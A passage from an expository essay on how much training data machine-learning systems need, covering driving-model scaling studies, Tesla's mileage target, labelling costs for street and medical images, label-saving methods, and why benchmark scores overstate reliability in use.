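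The likely cause is that small mistakes add up. If the network steers slightly too far left in an open-loop test, the next image still comes from the recording, in which the human driver is in the middle of the lane, so the error of a few centimetres does not carry over. In a closed-loop test, the car has moved left, and the next image shows a view that is less common in the training data. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car further from the situations it has learned to handle. Thousands more hours of good human driving contain few examples of how to recover from this. Naumann and colleagues suggest adding such examples or training the model in closed loop.

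Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), working with the carmaker Li Auto, found a partly similar pattern in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They trained on up to 4 million demonstrations, or about 30,000 hours. In open-loop tests, the error fell as n^(-0.188), where n is the number of demonstrations, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%. Halving the error would take about 40 times as much data.

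Their closed-loop scores, from 100 reconstructed scenes, did not follow a power law. Navigation and efficiency scores kept rising, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The researchers caution that the conditions in their open-loop and closed-loop tests did not fully match.

Choosing the right data made a large difference. Zheng and colleagues added examples of two kinds of scene that the model handled badly, while keeping the total at 2 million demonstrations. Raising one kind from 4,972 examples to 21,836 cut its open-loop error by 33%. If that kind of scene followed the overall curve, the same reduction without targeting would take about eight times as much data of every kind. That is about 14 million extra demonstrations, compared with the roughly 17,000 examples added for that scene.

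Waymo, the driverless taxi company, got a more encouraging result. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used about 450,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The models predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models of different sizes and plotted the error against the total computing used in training, which grows with both model size and the number of training examples.

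The error followed a power law in computing, and adding a floor improved the fit. The best model size grew roughly as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, where C is the amount of computing. With ten times the computing, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and is trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. Waymo summarises this as model size growing 1.5 times as fast as data. The best driving models were about one-fiftieth the size of the best language models trained with the same computing, and so used far more data for their size. The researchers suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so it takes many hours of driving to collect enough unusual cases.

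Baniodeh and colleagues do not know whether their floor reflects how unpredictable traffic is. They think it more likely comes from the limited data set, overlapping training examples and the simplified scene descriptions their models receive.

They then adapted the models to drive a simulated car along a route, and the number of failed scenes kept falling as training compute grew. They concluded that open-loop scores can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

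### Why the driving studies disagree

Waymo says the results differ because earlier studies compared models with different designs, while its own changed only the scale. This may explain some of the disagreement but not the NVIDIA plateau, because Naumann and colleagues also kept the basic design fixed as they added data.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained an imitation model on up to about 80,000 nine-second scenes from a public Waymo data set. The model's closed-loop performance improved with more scenes, but the curve flattened after roughly 20,000, or 50 hours of driving.

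| Study | What the model receives | Closed-loop measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naumann and colleagues | Camera images | Distance before leaving the drivable area | No gain after 256 hours |
| Zheng and colleagues | Camera images and laser scans | Scores for safety, comfort, rules, efficiency and navigation | Safety gains slow, navigation keeps improving |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Positions of road users, a map and traffic lights | Scenes with a collision, or with much more or less progress than a human driver | Failures keep falling |
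| Jeon and colleagues | Positions of vehicles and a map | Collisions, leaving the road and progress towards the goal | Gains flatten after about 20,000 scenes |

The measures probably explain much of this. Waymo counted a scene as a failure if the car collided, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. A model that imitates people more closely will do better on the two distance conditions almost by definition, so this closed-loop measure partly resembles an open-loop one. Waymo reports the three kinds of failure as one total, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

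Waymo's scenes also lasted only 30 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car takes 36 seconds to cover the one kilometre that NVIDIA's car averaged before failing, so a 30-second test would have ended before some of its failures happened.

The inputs matter too. NVIDIA's network learned from real photographs but then drove using a simulator's artificial images. Waymo's models received a list of positions and a map, which look much the same in a simulator as on the road. The simulated images could therefore partly explain NVIDIA's plateau, although the attempt to correct for them made no difference. But they can't explain every plateau, because the gains also flattened for Jeon and colleagues' model, which received positions and a map.

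That leaves scale and training method. Waymo had about 55 times as much data as NVIDIA and enlarged its models along with the data. Jeon and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in a simulator and receives rewards for driving well. It had much lower collision and off-road rates than their imitation model, using no more than 10,000 scenes. This fits the explanation that mistakes add up, since reinforcement learning exposes the model to the results of its own errors.

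Even so, both models detected danger late. Jeon and colleagues applied a simple classifier to each model's internal activity to extract its predictions of where other vehicles would go. Before a collision, the signal for the vehicle the model was about to hit became strong only in the last second, too late to avoid the crash. With more training data, the imitation model had learned to ignore distant vehicles, but not to pick out the dangerous one among those nearby.

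A developer can reasonably use an open-loop curve to choose between two versions of the same design, especially after checking that closed-loop results move in the same direction. Using the curve to predict how safely a car will drive is much riskier. None of the four studies gives a formula for converting centimetres of prediction error into collisions per mile.

### Tesla's ten billion miles

The best-known public forecast of a driving data requirement, Elon Musk's, is much cruder than any of these curves. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company needed about 10 billion miles of real-world driving data to achieve safe unsupervised driving. According to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), a report on the Chinese portal Sina, Tesla's safety page showed on 4 May 2026 that its fleet had passed that total. The miles came from customers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised),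 a system that steers and brakes while the owner watches the road.

Customers did not get an unsupervised version. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October, Tesla's head of AI gave a target of the second quarter of 2027. Even then, owners would first have to add their cars to Tesla's robotaxi service, and the cars would drive unsupervised only where the service already runs. Tesla's fleet was covering about 29 million miles a day in late April. At that pace, it will have driven nearly 20 billion miles by April 2027, about twice Musk's figure.

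Musk has since said at Tesla's annual meeting that he would be shocked if the software did not work everywhere in the world in 2027, although its availability would depend on regulators, according to trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026).

The episode shows that reaching a mileage total did not by itself make the system ready for release. It is weaker evidence that 10 billion miles was too little training data, because release also depends on testing, regulators and Tesla's own plans. The reported forecast included no target error rate or learning curve, so there is no measured result to compare it with.

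Miles are also a poor measure of training data. Waymo's study used 5.6 million miles, less than a thousandth of Musk's figure. Zheng and colleagues used a few thousand well-chosen examples to make a large difference to performance on one kind of scene.

The 10 billion supervised miles also don't show how the system would perform alone, because the owner was there to correct its mistakes. Tesla had far fewer unsupervised miles, reporting about 380,000 in July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and nearly 2 million by October. On 2 December it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but it did not make clear whether this total included supervised driving (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

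## What does labelled data cost, and how can the bill be reduced?

A fleet of cars can record video much faster than people can label it. Outlining every car in the 100,000 street images from *How Much More Data Do I Need?* would take one person about 520 to 1,390 eight-hour days.

This covers only cars, with one attempt at labelling each. *DeepBbox* (2019), which presents software for tightening loosely drawn boxes, puts the median time for an ordinary box at 7 to 35 seconds, or 55 seconds if annotators have to redraw boxes that fail a check.

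A driving system also needs to know how far away an object is and which way it faces. Annotators therefore draw three-dimensional boxes, often around points measured by a laser scanner (lidar). *The Why, When, and How to Use Active Learning* (2024) gathers published labelling times:

| Label | Reported time |
| --- | --- |
| 3D box drawn by hand | 114 seconds |
| 3D box drawn with help from a detector | 30 seconds |
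| 3D box that software fits after an annotator clicks on the object | 3.7 seconds |
| Every part of one street image | Up to 90 minutes |

At 90 minutes each, 100,000 images would take one person 18,750 working days, or about 75 years.

Market prices for labelling 3D boxes are low. *Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning for 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses US prices of 12 cents per frame plus 4 cents per box, so labelling 100,000 frames with ten cars each would cost $52,000. Someone who spent 114 seconds on each box would bring in about $1.26 an hour in box fees, so companies that charge these prices presumably rely on software, very low wages or both.

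### What specialists cost

Medical labels cost more because the annotator is usually a doctor. Azizi, Culp and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, estimated the cost from published reading times and average US salaries:

| Image | Time for one reading | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Skin photographs | 1 minute | $2.86 |
| Chest X-ray | 2 minutes | $6.95 |
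| Mammogram | 6 minutes | $20.50 |
| Pathology slide | 10 minutes | $23 |

Having 100,000 chest X-rays read once each would therefore cost $695,000, about 13 times as much as the street images. Azizi and colleagues report that 3 to 10 clinicians typically label each case, so labelling one mammogram would cost between $60 and $205, excluding the cost of resolving disagreements among the clinicians.

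Outlining a structure in a three-dimensional scan takes longer still. *How Well Do Supervised 3D Models Transfer to Medical Imaging Tasks?* (2025) estimates that a trained radiologist needs 30 to 60 minutes for each organ in a CT scan. Projects often save specialists' time by giving the early work to less senior staff. In *Rapid vessel segmentation and reconstruction of head and neck angiograms*, ten technologists corrected outlines made by software, two radiologists checked the results, and a more senior radiologist settled disagreements. At about 22 minutes each, the 18,259 scans would have taken nearly 6,700 hours.

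Even quick labels require capable annotators. In *On the construction of a large-scale database*, marking defects in lung images took about 3.5 minutes per study, but the project dropped five of the eight nuclear medicine fellows it recruited because of unsatisfactory annotations or scheduling conflicts. Such costs are hard to budget for in advance. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that medical imaging papers rarely report the labelling time per image or how much it varies between annotators.

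Sometimes a doctor's opinion isn't a good enough label, and developers have to wait to learn what happened to the patient. Azizi and colleagues' mammography model had to predict whether a biopsy would confirm cancer within 39 months of screening, so the final label for a healthy patient came more than three years after the image. Their US mammograms spanned 17 years.

### When readers disagree

In *Merlin Plus*, Bassi, Li and colleagues (2026) collected outlines of tumours in nine organs, including the stomach, bladder and uterus. When two radiologists outlined the same tumours, their outlines had an average Dice score of 53%. Earlier researchers had reported a median of 86% for pancreatic tumours. The best model scored 34% on scans from outside the hospital that supplied its training data, which is low, but less so when compared with the 53% between radiologists.

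Simple yes-or-no labels show how this limits measured accuracy. Let m be the model's true accuracy and t the share of test labels that are correct. If the model and the labels make mistakes independently,

measured accuracy = m × t + (1 − m) × (1 − t).

The last term covers the cases in which the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. With labels that are 90% correct, a perfect model would score 90% and a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 86%. If three readers, each 90% accurate, vote independently on each case, the majority is right 97.2% of the time and the 95% model scores about 92.5%, but the test labels would cost three times as much.

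In practice, readers' mistakes are often not independent. If every reader tends to overlook small tumours, a model trained on their labels may learn to overlook them too, and a test based on the same readers' labels will count those misses as correct and overstate the model's accuracy. Adding more readers with the same habit won't help, which is a good reason to pay for biopsies or follow-up.

*Tuning vision foundation models for rectal cancer segmentation from CT scans* collected about 15 annotations for each of 297 cases. Accuracy often varied considerably between doctors on the same case, especially among novices.

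Random mistakes do less harm in training, because a model can average over many examples. If a fraction e of yes-or-no labels is wrong at random, the apparent difference between sick and healthy patients shrinks to 1 − 2e of its true size, while the scatter stays about the same. The developer then needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many examples, or about 1.6 times as many at a 10% error rate. Labelling that many images once costs less than having every image in the original set read three times, unless images are scarce.

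This rule of thumb can fail badly. In the contact lens experiment that Kadie described, errors and an irrelevant attribute multiplied the requirement more than twentyfold. But the rule fits Gulshan and colleagues' finding that extra grades mattered much less for training images than for tuning images. A developer with a fixed budget should probably label many training images once and fewer test images several times.

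### How many examples to buy

The start-up in the example from Mahmood and colleagues pays a price c for each labelled image and a penalty P if its detector falls short of the performance target. The example has so far assumed that the company knows how many images it needs. In practice it has only an estimate from a learning curve, so it has to weigh the price of extra images against the risk of buying too few.

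Suppose it can buy data only once. Let F(n) be the probability that n new images are enough, and f(n) the density of that probability, meaning how fast F rises with each extra image. Then

expected cost = c × n + P × (1 − F(n)).

One more image adds c to the bill and reduces the expected penalty by P × f(n). The company should keep buying until these are equal, at

f(n) = c / P.

A bell-shaped density equals c/P at two values of n, and the company should buy the larger amount. The smaller is the worst amount to buy, because the company would spend a lot and still almost certainly miss the target. The company should also compare the expected cost at the larger n with the cost of buying nothing and paying the penalty.

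The table shows what the rule gives when the requirement is normally distributed around 300,000 images and each image costs $1.

| Penalty | Standard deviation | Images to buy | Risk of falling short | Expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 50,000 | 402,000 | 2% | $423,000 |
| $10 million | 50,000 | 448,000 | 0.15% | $463,000 |
| $1 million | 100,000 | 466,000 | 5% | $514,000 |

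A company that bought exactly 300,000 images would have a 50% chance of paying the $1 million penalty, so its expected cost would be $800,000. The extra 102,000 images are well worth buying.

Making the penalty ten times as large adds only 46,000 images to the order. Doubling the standard deviation from 50,000 to 100,000 adds 64,000 images and raises the expected cost by about $90,000, so a larger pilot that cut it from 100,000 to 50,000 would be worth up to that amount.

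Labelling 300,000 chest X-rays would cost about $2.1 million, or $7 each, so a company facing a $1 million penalty should drop the project.

In practice, the company doesn't know the distribution of its data requirement in advance. Mahmood and colleagues' method, Learn-Optimize-Collect (LOC), estimates it from the pilot. LOC randomly resamples the points on the learning curve many times, fits a curve to each resample, and uses the spread of the resulting requirements as the distribution. If the team can buy data in several rounds, LOC repeats the estimate after each one.

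They tested LOC in simulations against the usual approach of fitting one power law and buying the amount it gives. These are the results for two segmentation tasks using driving data:

| Data set | Rounds | Missed target, one power law | Missed target, LOC | LOC's spending above the minimum, when it succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BDD100K | 1 | 77% | 12% | 203% |
| BDD100K | 5 | 23% | 0% | 35% |
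| nuScenes | 1 | 95% | 52% | 16% |
| nuScenes | 5 | 62% | 0% | 4% |

The reduction in failures is large, but a 52% failure rate is still surprisingly high. These simulations set the penalty for falling short at ten million times the price of an image, the same ratio as in the table's $10 million example, so with a correct distribution LOC should almost never have fallen short. The estimated distributions for nuScenes must have been badly wrong, and only the later rounds of buying made up for the error.

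Mahmood and colleagues also let the simulated team buy unlabelled images at a lower price. When an unlabelled street image cost a hundredth as much as a labelled one, LOC reduced one-round failures from 79% to 30%, but its successful runs cost on average over 14 times the minimum. Cheap unlabelled data can help, but it is hard to know how much to buy.

### Pretraining on unlabelled images

REMEDIS, the pretraining method that Azizi and colleagues developed at Google, starts with a network already trained on everyday photographs. It makes two altered copies of each unlabelled medical image and trains the network to produce similar internal descriptions for copies of the same image and different ones for copies of different images. To do this well, the network must detect features that survive the alterations. The developer then fine-tunes it on a smaller labelled set.

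Azizi and colleagues tested how many labels REMEDIS needed when they moved a model to a new clinical setting. REMEDIS matched a network that was pretrained only on everyday photographs and given all of the new labels, while using 33% of those labels for skin conditions and 6% for finding cancer in lymph nodes. At their estimated prices, that would save $33,000 for skin conditions and $385,000 for lymph nodes.

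For mammograms, REMEDIS matched the comparison network with less than a tenth of the labels. But that network had an AUC of only 0.734 at the US hospital, and REMEDIS reached just 0.750 with every available label, so needing fewer labels is of little benefit if the resulting model is too weak to use.

The method also needs many images. For one eye disease, the team pretrained on 2.3 million unlabelled retinal photographs. *A foundation model for generalizable disease detection from retinal images* used 1.6 million to train RETFound, a general-purpose model for eye images that learns by filling in hidden patches. Its developers reported that it outperformed several other models while using fewer labels.

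Later tests were less flattering. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, compared RETFound with networks about a tenth of its size that had learned only from everyday photographs. Pretraining of some kind always helped, by 5 to 18 percentage points. But RETFound came first only at grading diabetic retinopathy, with 71% accuracy. For detecting macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, the best small network scored 99.24% and RETFound 99.06%. (To judge by the steps between the scores, that gap is probably a single image.)

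Isztl and colleagues gave every model the full set of labels, so they did not test whether RETFound needs fewer. *Is an Ultra Large Natural Image-Based Foundation Model Superior* (2025) varied the number of labels and found that RETFound predicted diseases elsewhere in the body from retinal photographs better than a general-purpose model did, at every amount of labelled data tested. Specialised pretraining seems most useful when the relevant signs are subtle and labels are scarce.

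Newer models for three-dimensional scans also greatly reduce the need for labels, but within clear limits. *VoxForge* (2026) presents a model for MRI, CT and PET scans. At outlining structures in CT scans, the model matched SPECTRE, a rival trained on all the labels, using only a tenth of them. With heart MRI, halving the labelled cases from 160 to 80 lowered its Dice score only from 90.9% to 89.5%, but with eight cases the score was 74.7%.

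Missing labels seem to reduce accuracy more in outlining than in classification, probably because the model has to learn exactly where a structure ends. *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining* (2026) found this difference across several brain tasks. The model's average Dice score for outlining was 68.3% with half the labels and 61.5% with a quarter.

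Pretraining replaces some labelling costs with computing costs, which is often worthwhile. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2024), in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data*, estimated that the final training run for RETFound's retinal photograph model cost about $10,000. They used a different training method on 75,000 images to build RETFound-Green for less than $100. RETFound-Green performed better in 68 of 119 comparisons, and the original did in 13. These figures exclude failed experiments, but even several times $10,000 is much less than the $385,000 of pathologists' time.

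Spending more on computing does not reliably produce a better model, though. *Towards Brain MRI Foundation Models for the Clinic* (2026), a report on a competition, found that pretraining improved results on scans from new sources, but that larger models and longer pretraining added little.

### Choosing which images to label

With active learning, developers try to spend the labelling budget on the most useful images. A model trained on a small labelled set processes the unlabelled images, and a selection rule picks those expected to improve it most, often the ones with the least certain predictions. Experts label these images, the developer retrains the model, and the cycle repeats. Hamarneh (2025) describes active learning as a possible way for radiology to cope with its need for expert labels.

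The cycle needs a reasonable model to start, because correcting a bad outline can take as long as drawing a new one. Bassi and colleagues had no such model for their nine organs, so they trained a first one from radiologists' written reports alone, which gave the number, size and location of the tumours. They then adjusted the model's outlines to fit the reports, and radiologists corrected the outlines that needed the most adjustment. In three cycles over five months, four radiologists produced 1,153 checked outlines.

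To measure the time saved, one radiologist outlined 20 scans both from scratch and by correcting the model's drafts. The average time fell from 16 minutes to 3 for scans with only small tumours, and from 52 minutes to 18 for those with larger ones. The time saved in practice was probably smaller, because these 20 scans were a random sample, while the cycle sent radiologists the worst drafts.

A speed-up can also look large because the tool was compared with a slow method. *IMVS* (2026), a tool for outlining scans with a few pen strokes, was 22.3 times as fast as drawing every slice by hand. It was 14.4 times as fast as a more sensible manual method, in which annotators could copy the outline from one slice and edit it on the next.

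The evidence that choosing which images to correct helps is weaker than the evidence above for drafts and drawing tools. In *Streamlining the annotation process by radiologists of volumetric medical images*, researchers trained one model using corrections to 46 prioritised liver scans and another using corrections to 46 random ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, the first model scored 0.81 and the second 0.83.

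*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026), a critical review, describes a more successful test with 1,941 CT and MRI scans. A selection rule based on size and uncertainty reached strong results in fewer rounds than random choice. Uncertainty alone sometimes did worse, and the best rule depended on the data set.

In driving, the value of active learning can depend on how the annotation company charges. *Exploring Diversity-based Active Learning* compared selection rules under different pricing schemes. When the company charged only per frame, random choice became a strong competitor, and the gap between the uncertainty rule and the others shrank. One likely reason is that uncertain frames tend to contain many objects, so they are expensive to label under per-box pricing but good value under per-frame pricing. A team should therefore compare selection rules using its own supplier's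 prices.

### Automatic labels

Unlike software that drives a car, software that labels a driving log can use frames recorded later. A distant sign may be a blur in one frame and clear two seconds later. *VRSO* (2024) uses images from different points along a drive to reconstruct signs and other static objects in three dimensions, then projects each one back into every frame to produce labels.

VRSO took 95 hours of computing to process 1,150 clips from a public Waymo data set. Its developers estimated that people would need 1,541 eight-hour days to draw the data set's 12 million 3D boxes, even at 3.7 seconds each. They call their method over 16 times faster, apparently because they divided 1,541 days by 95 hours. With both times in hours, the ratio is about 130.

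Neither number fairly measures the saving, because VRSO labels only static objects and the 12 million boxes include vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The developers also show examples in which the human annotators missed a sign or placed a box badly, but a few chosen examples don't show how often each method is wrong.

Some faster methods still use human annotators but require less detail from them. In *Weakly Supervised 3D Object Detection from Lidar Point Cloud* (2020), annotators marked most vehicles with two clicks on an overhead view, taking 2.5 seconds per vehicle. The average position errors were about 0.25 metres along one axis and 0.75 metres along the other. A model may be able to learn from such imprecise labels, especially alongside some exact ones, but the imprecise labels would be a poor way to judge whether a car stops in time.

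Assisted labelling can also slow down on new equipment. The 3.7-second figure comes from *Leveraging Pre-Trained 3D Object Detection Models For Fast Ground Truth Generation* (2018) and covers only cars in a well-known public data set. On recordings from the researchers' own vehicle, with lower-quality lidar and camera images, each box took about 6 seconds.

Labelling less data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. *MixSup* (2024) reports that training a lidar detector on a tenth of the Waymo frames reduced its score from 64.7 to 51.6. The researchers therefore combined exact boxes for a tenth of the objects with rough three-click labels, which each take 14% as long as an exact box. If every remaining object gets a rough label, labelling takes about 23% as long as drawing exact boxes for all of them. However, the researchers made the rough labels in their training experiments by distorting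 exact boxes, so they did not test how real annotators' mistakes affect a detector.

Language models can label medical text in much the same way. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* used GPT-5.3 to find statements in radiology reports that a patient does not have a condition. Labelling 4,200 reports by hand would have taken an estimated 63 to 126 hours. GPT-5.3 would label them for about $76, after 6 to 12 hours of work on its instructions. The task was unusually suitable for automatic labelling, because independent annotators agreed almost perfectly on a sample of 1,000 reports. Automatic labels would be much harder to check where specialists disagree as much as the radiologists in Bassi and colleagues' study did.

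### Synthetic images

A developer can also generate training images. In a driving simulator, the labels are free because the program that draws a cyclist already has the cyclist's exact position. The weakness is distribution shift, meaning that the artificial images differ from real ones, and a model can learn to rely on details that exist only in the artificial images.

Medical developers more often train a generator on real scans to produce synthetic ones. DERETFound, a successor to RETFound, was trained on over a million synthetic retinal photographs before real ones. It used 150,786 real images, compared with RETFound's 904,170, and performed comparably.

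Using synthetic images did not reduce the cost. Generating them and training on them took about 45% more computing than the original model, and Engelmann and Bernabeu put the cost at $14,000, up from $10,000. RETFound-Green then did at least as well overall with half as many real images and no synthetic ones. Synthetic images can still make sense when a hospital can't share its data, but in this case a better training method saved more data, computing and money.

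A generator also has limited ability to add what its source images lack. If a rare disease is missing from the 150,000 real photographs, a million synthetic ones are unlikely to show it correctly.

### Labels for the test set

All these methods reduce the number of training labels, and researchers can measure the effect only because they keep the test labels unchanged. In one experiment, for example, *KneePreM* (2026) cut the training set from 703 knee scans to 211 but kept the same validation and test sets.

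Most of the shortcuts would make a test set unreliable. If a team uses the same software to label its training and test images, the model will be marked correct when it repeats the software's habitual mistakes. Active learning would fill the test set with difficult cases, so the score would not estimate how often the model fails on ordinary patients or streets.

Correcting a label drafted by software is less risky than accepting it as it is, but the draft may influence the person correcting it. *Training the next generation of physicians for artificial intelligence-assisted clinical neuroradiology* (Amiruddin, Yordanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this influence. Pairs of one neuroradiologist and one trainee labelled the same brain scans four times, a week apart, twice from scratch and twice by correcting the software's outlines. The difference between a pair's two attempts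 from scratch shows how consistent the pair is. If the corrected outlines differ from those made from scratch by much more than that, the drafts have probably affected the result.

Test images can leak into development even without their labels. *VoxForge* marks SPECTRE and other rival models whose pretraining data included images from the test set. In the study of 1,941 scans, the researchers stopped labelling when the average test score improved by less than 2%. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* points out that this test set had been used to decide when training ended, so it could no longer provide an independent evaluation.

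As models need fewer labelled training examples, testing takes up a larger share of the labelling budget. In Azizi and colleagues' lymph node task, REMEDIS reduced the training set from 17,904 slides to about 1,000, which would cost roughly $24,000 to label. Labelling the 9,303 test slides at the same $23 each would cost $214,000, or about 90% of the total, and that would pay for only one pathologist to read each slide.

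## Why does a high benchmark score not show that a system is reliable in use?

A benchmark score is a system's average performance on one set of test cases, but reliability in use depends on several factors that this average does not measure. More data of the same kind can improve only some of them.

| Why a high score can mislead | Does more data of the same kind help? |
| --- | --- |
| The test counts single mistakes, but harm comes from runs of them | Partly. There are fewer mistakes, but they may still come in runs |
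| Dangerous situations are rare | Yes, but often too slowly to be affordable |
| The model relies on a clue that works only in its own data, or conditions change | No, and it can make the score more misleading |
| The average hides a group of cases with poor results | Sometimes, if the data include enough of the group with correct labels |
| The workplace differs from the test | No |

### Mistakes per image and failures per hour

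Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 0.1% of images and so scores 99.9%. A camera that takes ten images a second records 36,000 an hour. If a pedestrian is always in view, the detector will make 36 such errors an hour.

A single miss rarely matters, so suppose the car is in danger only when the detector misses the same pedestrian five times in a row, or for half a second. If the misses were independent, the expected number of such runs per hour would be

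36,000 × 0.001^5 = 3.6 × 10^-11,

or about one in three million years of non-stop driving.

But the misses are not independent. If the detector misses someone in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, the next image will show the same coat and the same hedge. Let s be the chance that one miss is followed by another. An average run of misses then lasts 1/(1 − s) images, so the 36 misses form 36 × (1 − s) runs, and a fraction s^4 of those runs reach five images:

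dangerous runs per hour = 36 × (1 − s) × s^4.

| Chance that another miss follows a miss | Average time between dangerous runs |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% (independent misses) | 3 million years |
| 10% | 310 hours |
| 50% | 53 minutes |
| 80% | 20 minutes |

The detector scores 99.9% in every row. The values of s are invented, and the real value will vary with the detector and the scene. Even a modest correlation, however, invalidates the three-million-year estimate. Liu and Feng (2024) add in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that dangerous runs are still much rarer than single errors, which makes them harder for a model to learn from.

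More training data would probably reduce the 36 misses. If it halved them and s stayed at 80%, a dangerous run would still occur every 40 minutes. A second sensor helps only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first. If their errors were independent, a camera and a laser scanner that each miss 0.1% of pedestrians would both miss the same one only once in a million images. But heavy rain can affect both at once. Developers therefore need to measure how long misses last, using whole recorded drives instead of shuffled images.

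*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares the error rate of the best ImageNet classifiers with a target for road vehicles of at most one failure per 100 million driving hours. The classifiers are wrong about 1% of the time, even with five guesses per image. If every wrong image counted as a failure, a system processing ten images a second could make at most one error in 3.6 trillion images. The accuracy a detector actually needs is lower, because most errors are harmless.

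The choice of unit also matters for software that monitors hospital patients. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and scored it both per patient and per prediction.

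First they took one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Then they went through each stay hour by hour and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

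Tuttle and colleagues argue that scoring by stay overstates the model's performance. It ignores false alerts given more than eight hours before sepsis began. Patients without sepsis also typically left after about five hours, so the model had little time to give a false alert. Scoring by the hour also has a weakness, because the result depends on the window length the researchers choose. But doctors and nurses receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly result is closer to what they would experience.

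### Situations too rare to learn or test

Suppose one image in 100,000 shows a wheelchair user crossing a road at night, and a model needs 1,000 examples to handle this well. With random collection, the developer would need

1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million images.

At 12 cents a frame, labelling them would cost $12 million before anyone had drawn a single box.

A camera recording ten images a second could collect 100 million images in about 2,800 hours. But someone who takes ten seconds to cross the road appears in 100 consecutive images, so the 1,000 examples might show only ten people. Recording 1,000 separate crossings would take about 280,000 hours.

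That calculation is possible only because the developer already knows that the situation exists and how common it is. For situations that nobody has recorded yet, statisticians have a neat estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (cases seen).

The share of recorded cases that are the only one of their kind is a good estimate of how often new kinds turn up. This is because any recorded case, if it had arrived last, would have been new only if no other case of its kind was on record.

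If a team sorts 10,000 separately recorded road hazards into kinds and finds 200 kinds that occur only once, the estimated chance that the next hazard will be of a new kind is 2%. At that rate, a fleet that encounters 100 hazards a day can be expected to encounter about two new kinds every day. The estimate doesn't show what the new kinds will be or how dangerous they are. It also depends on how finely the team sorts the hazards and applies only to roads like those where they were recorded.

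More driving lowers the 2%, but how quickly depends on how many kinds of rare situation there are. The table shows the chance that the next image contains a kind of rare situation not seen before, assuming that images are drawn independently and 1% of them show rare situations.

| Images already collected | If there are 1,000 rare kinds, each 1 in 100,000 | If there are a million rare kinds, each 1 in 100 million |
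| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 0.37% | 0.999% |
| 1 million | 0.00005% | 0.99% |
| 100 million | Practically zero | 0.37% |

With a thousand rare kinds, a million images are plenty. With a million kinds, the same collection has covered almost none of the problem.

#### The curse of rarity

A model may learn little from rare events even when they are in its training data, a problem Liu and Feng call the curse of rarity. In each training step, the computer works out how to change the model's internal numbers to improve its results on each example in a batch, then averages these changes. Examples of uneventful driving contribute almost nothing useful about avoiding crashes, but they add random variation to the average.

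According to Liu and Feng, if safety-critical events make up a fraction p of the examples, the variance of the averaged change is at least 1/p times what it would be if the calculation ignored the contributions of ordinary examples. With one critical event per million examples, a developer would need at least a million times as much data to get an equally steady average.

The result assumes that the contributions of ordinary examples cancel out and that individual contributions vary about as much in ordinary driving as in critical events. Liu and Feng say the second assumption is most plausible at the start of training. The penalty is probably smaller once a model has learned ordinary driving and those examples no longer contribute large changes.

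Dangerous moments become even rarer as a self-driving car gets safer, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. Liu and Feng report that existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios of common to rare events below 1,000 to 1, while the ratios in safety-critical driving often exceed 1,000,000 to 1. They suggest training on more of the rare events, building models that generalise better, and preventing dangerous situations, for example by having the car drive defensively.

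In a 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng explained that the model needs data from both crashes and near misses, so that it can learn what fails and what works. Much of a crash recording may also be uninformative, because nothing dangerous happens until the last few seconds.

#### Can a data set ever be large enough?

If ten features of a street scene, such as the weather, light and road surface, can each take five values, they can combine in nearly ten million ways. In a paper subtitled *Why You Will Never Have Enough Images*, Goldman and Tsotsos cite a conservative estimate that a camera could capture at least 10^400 different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels.

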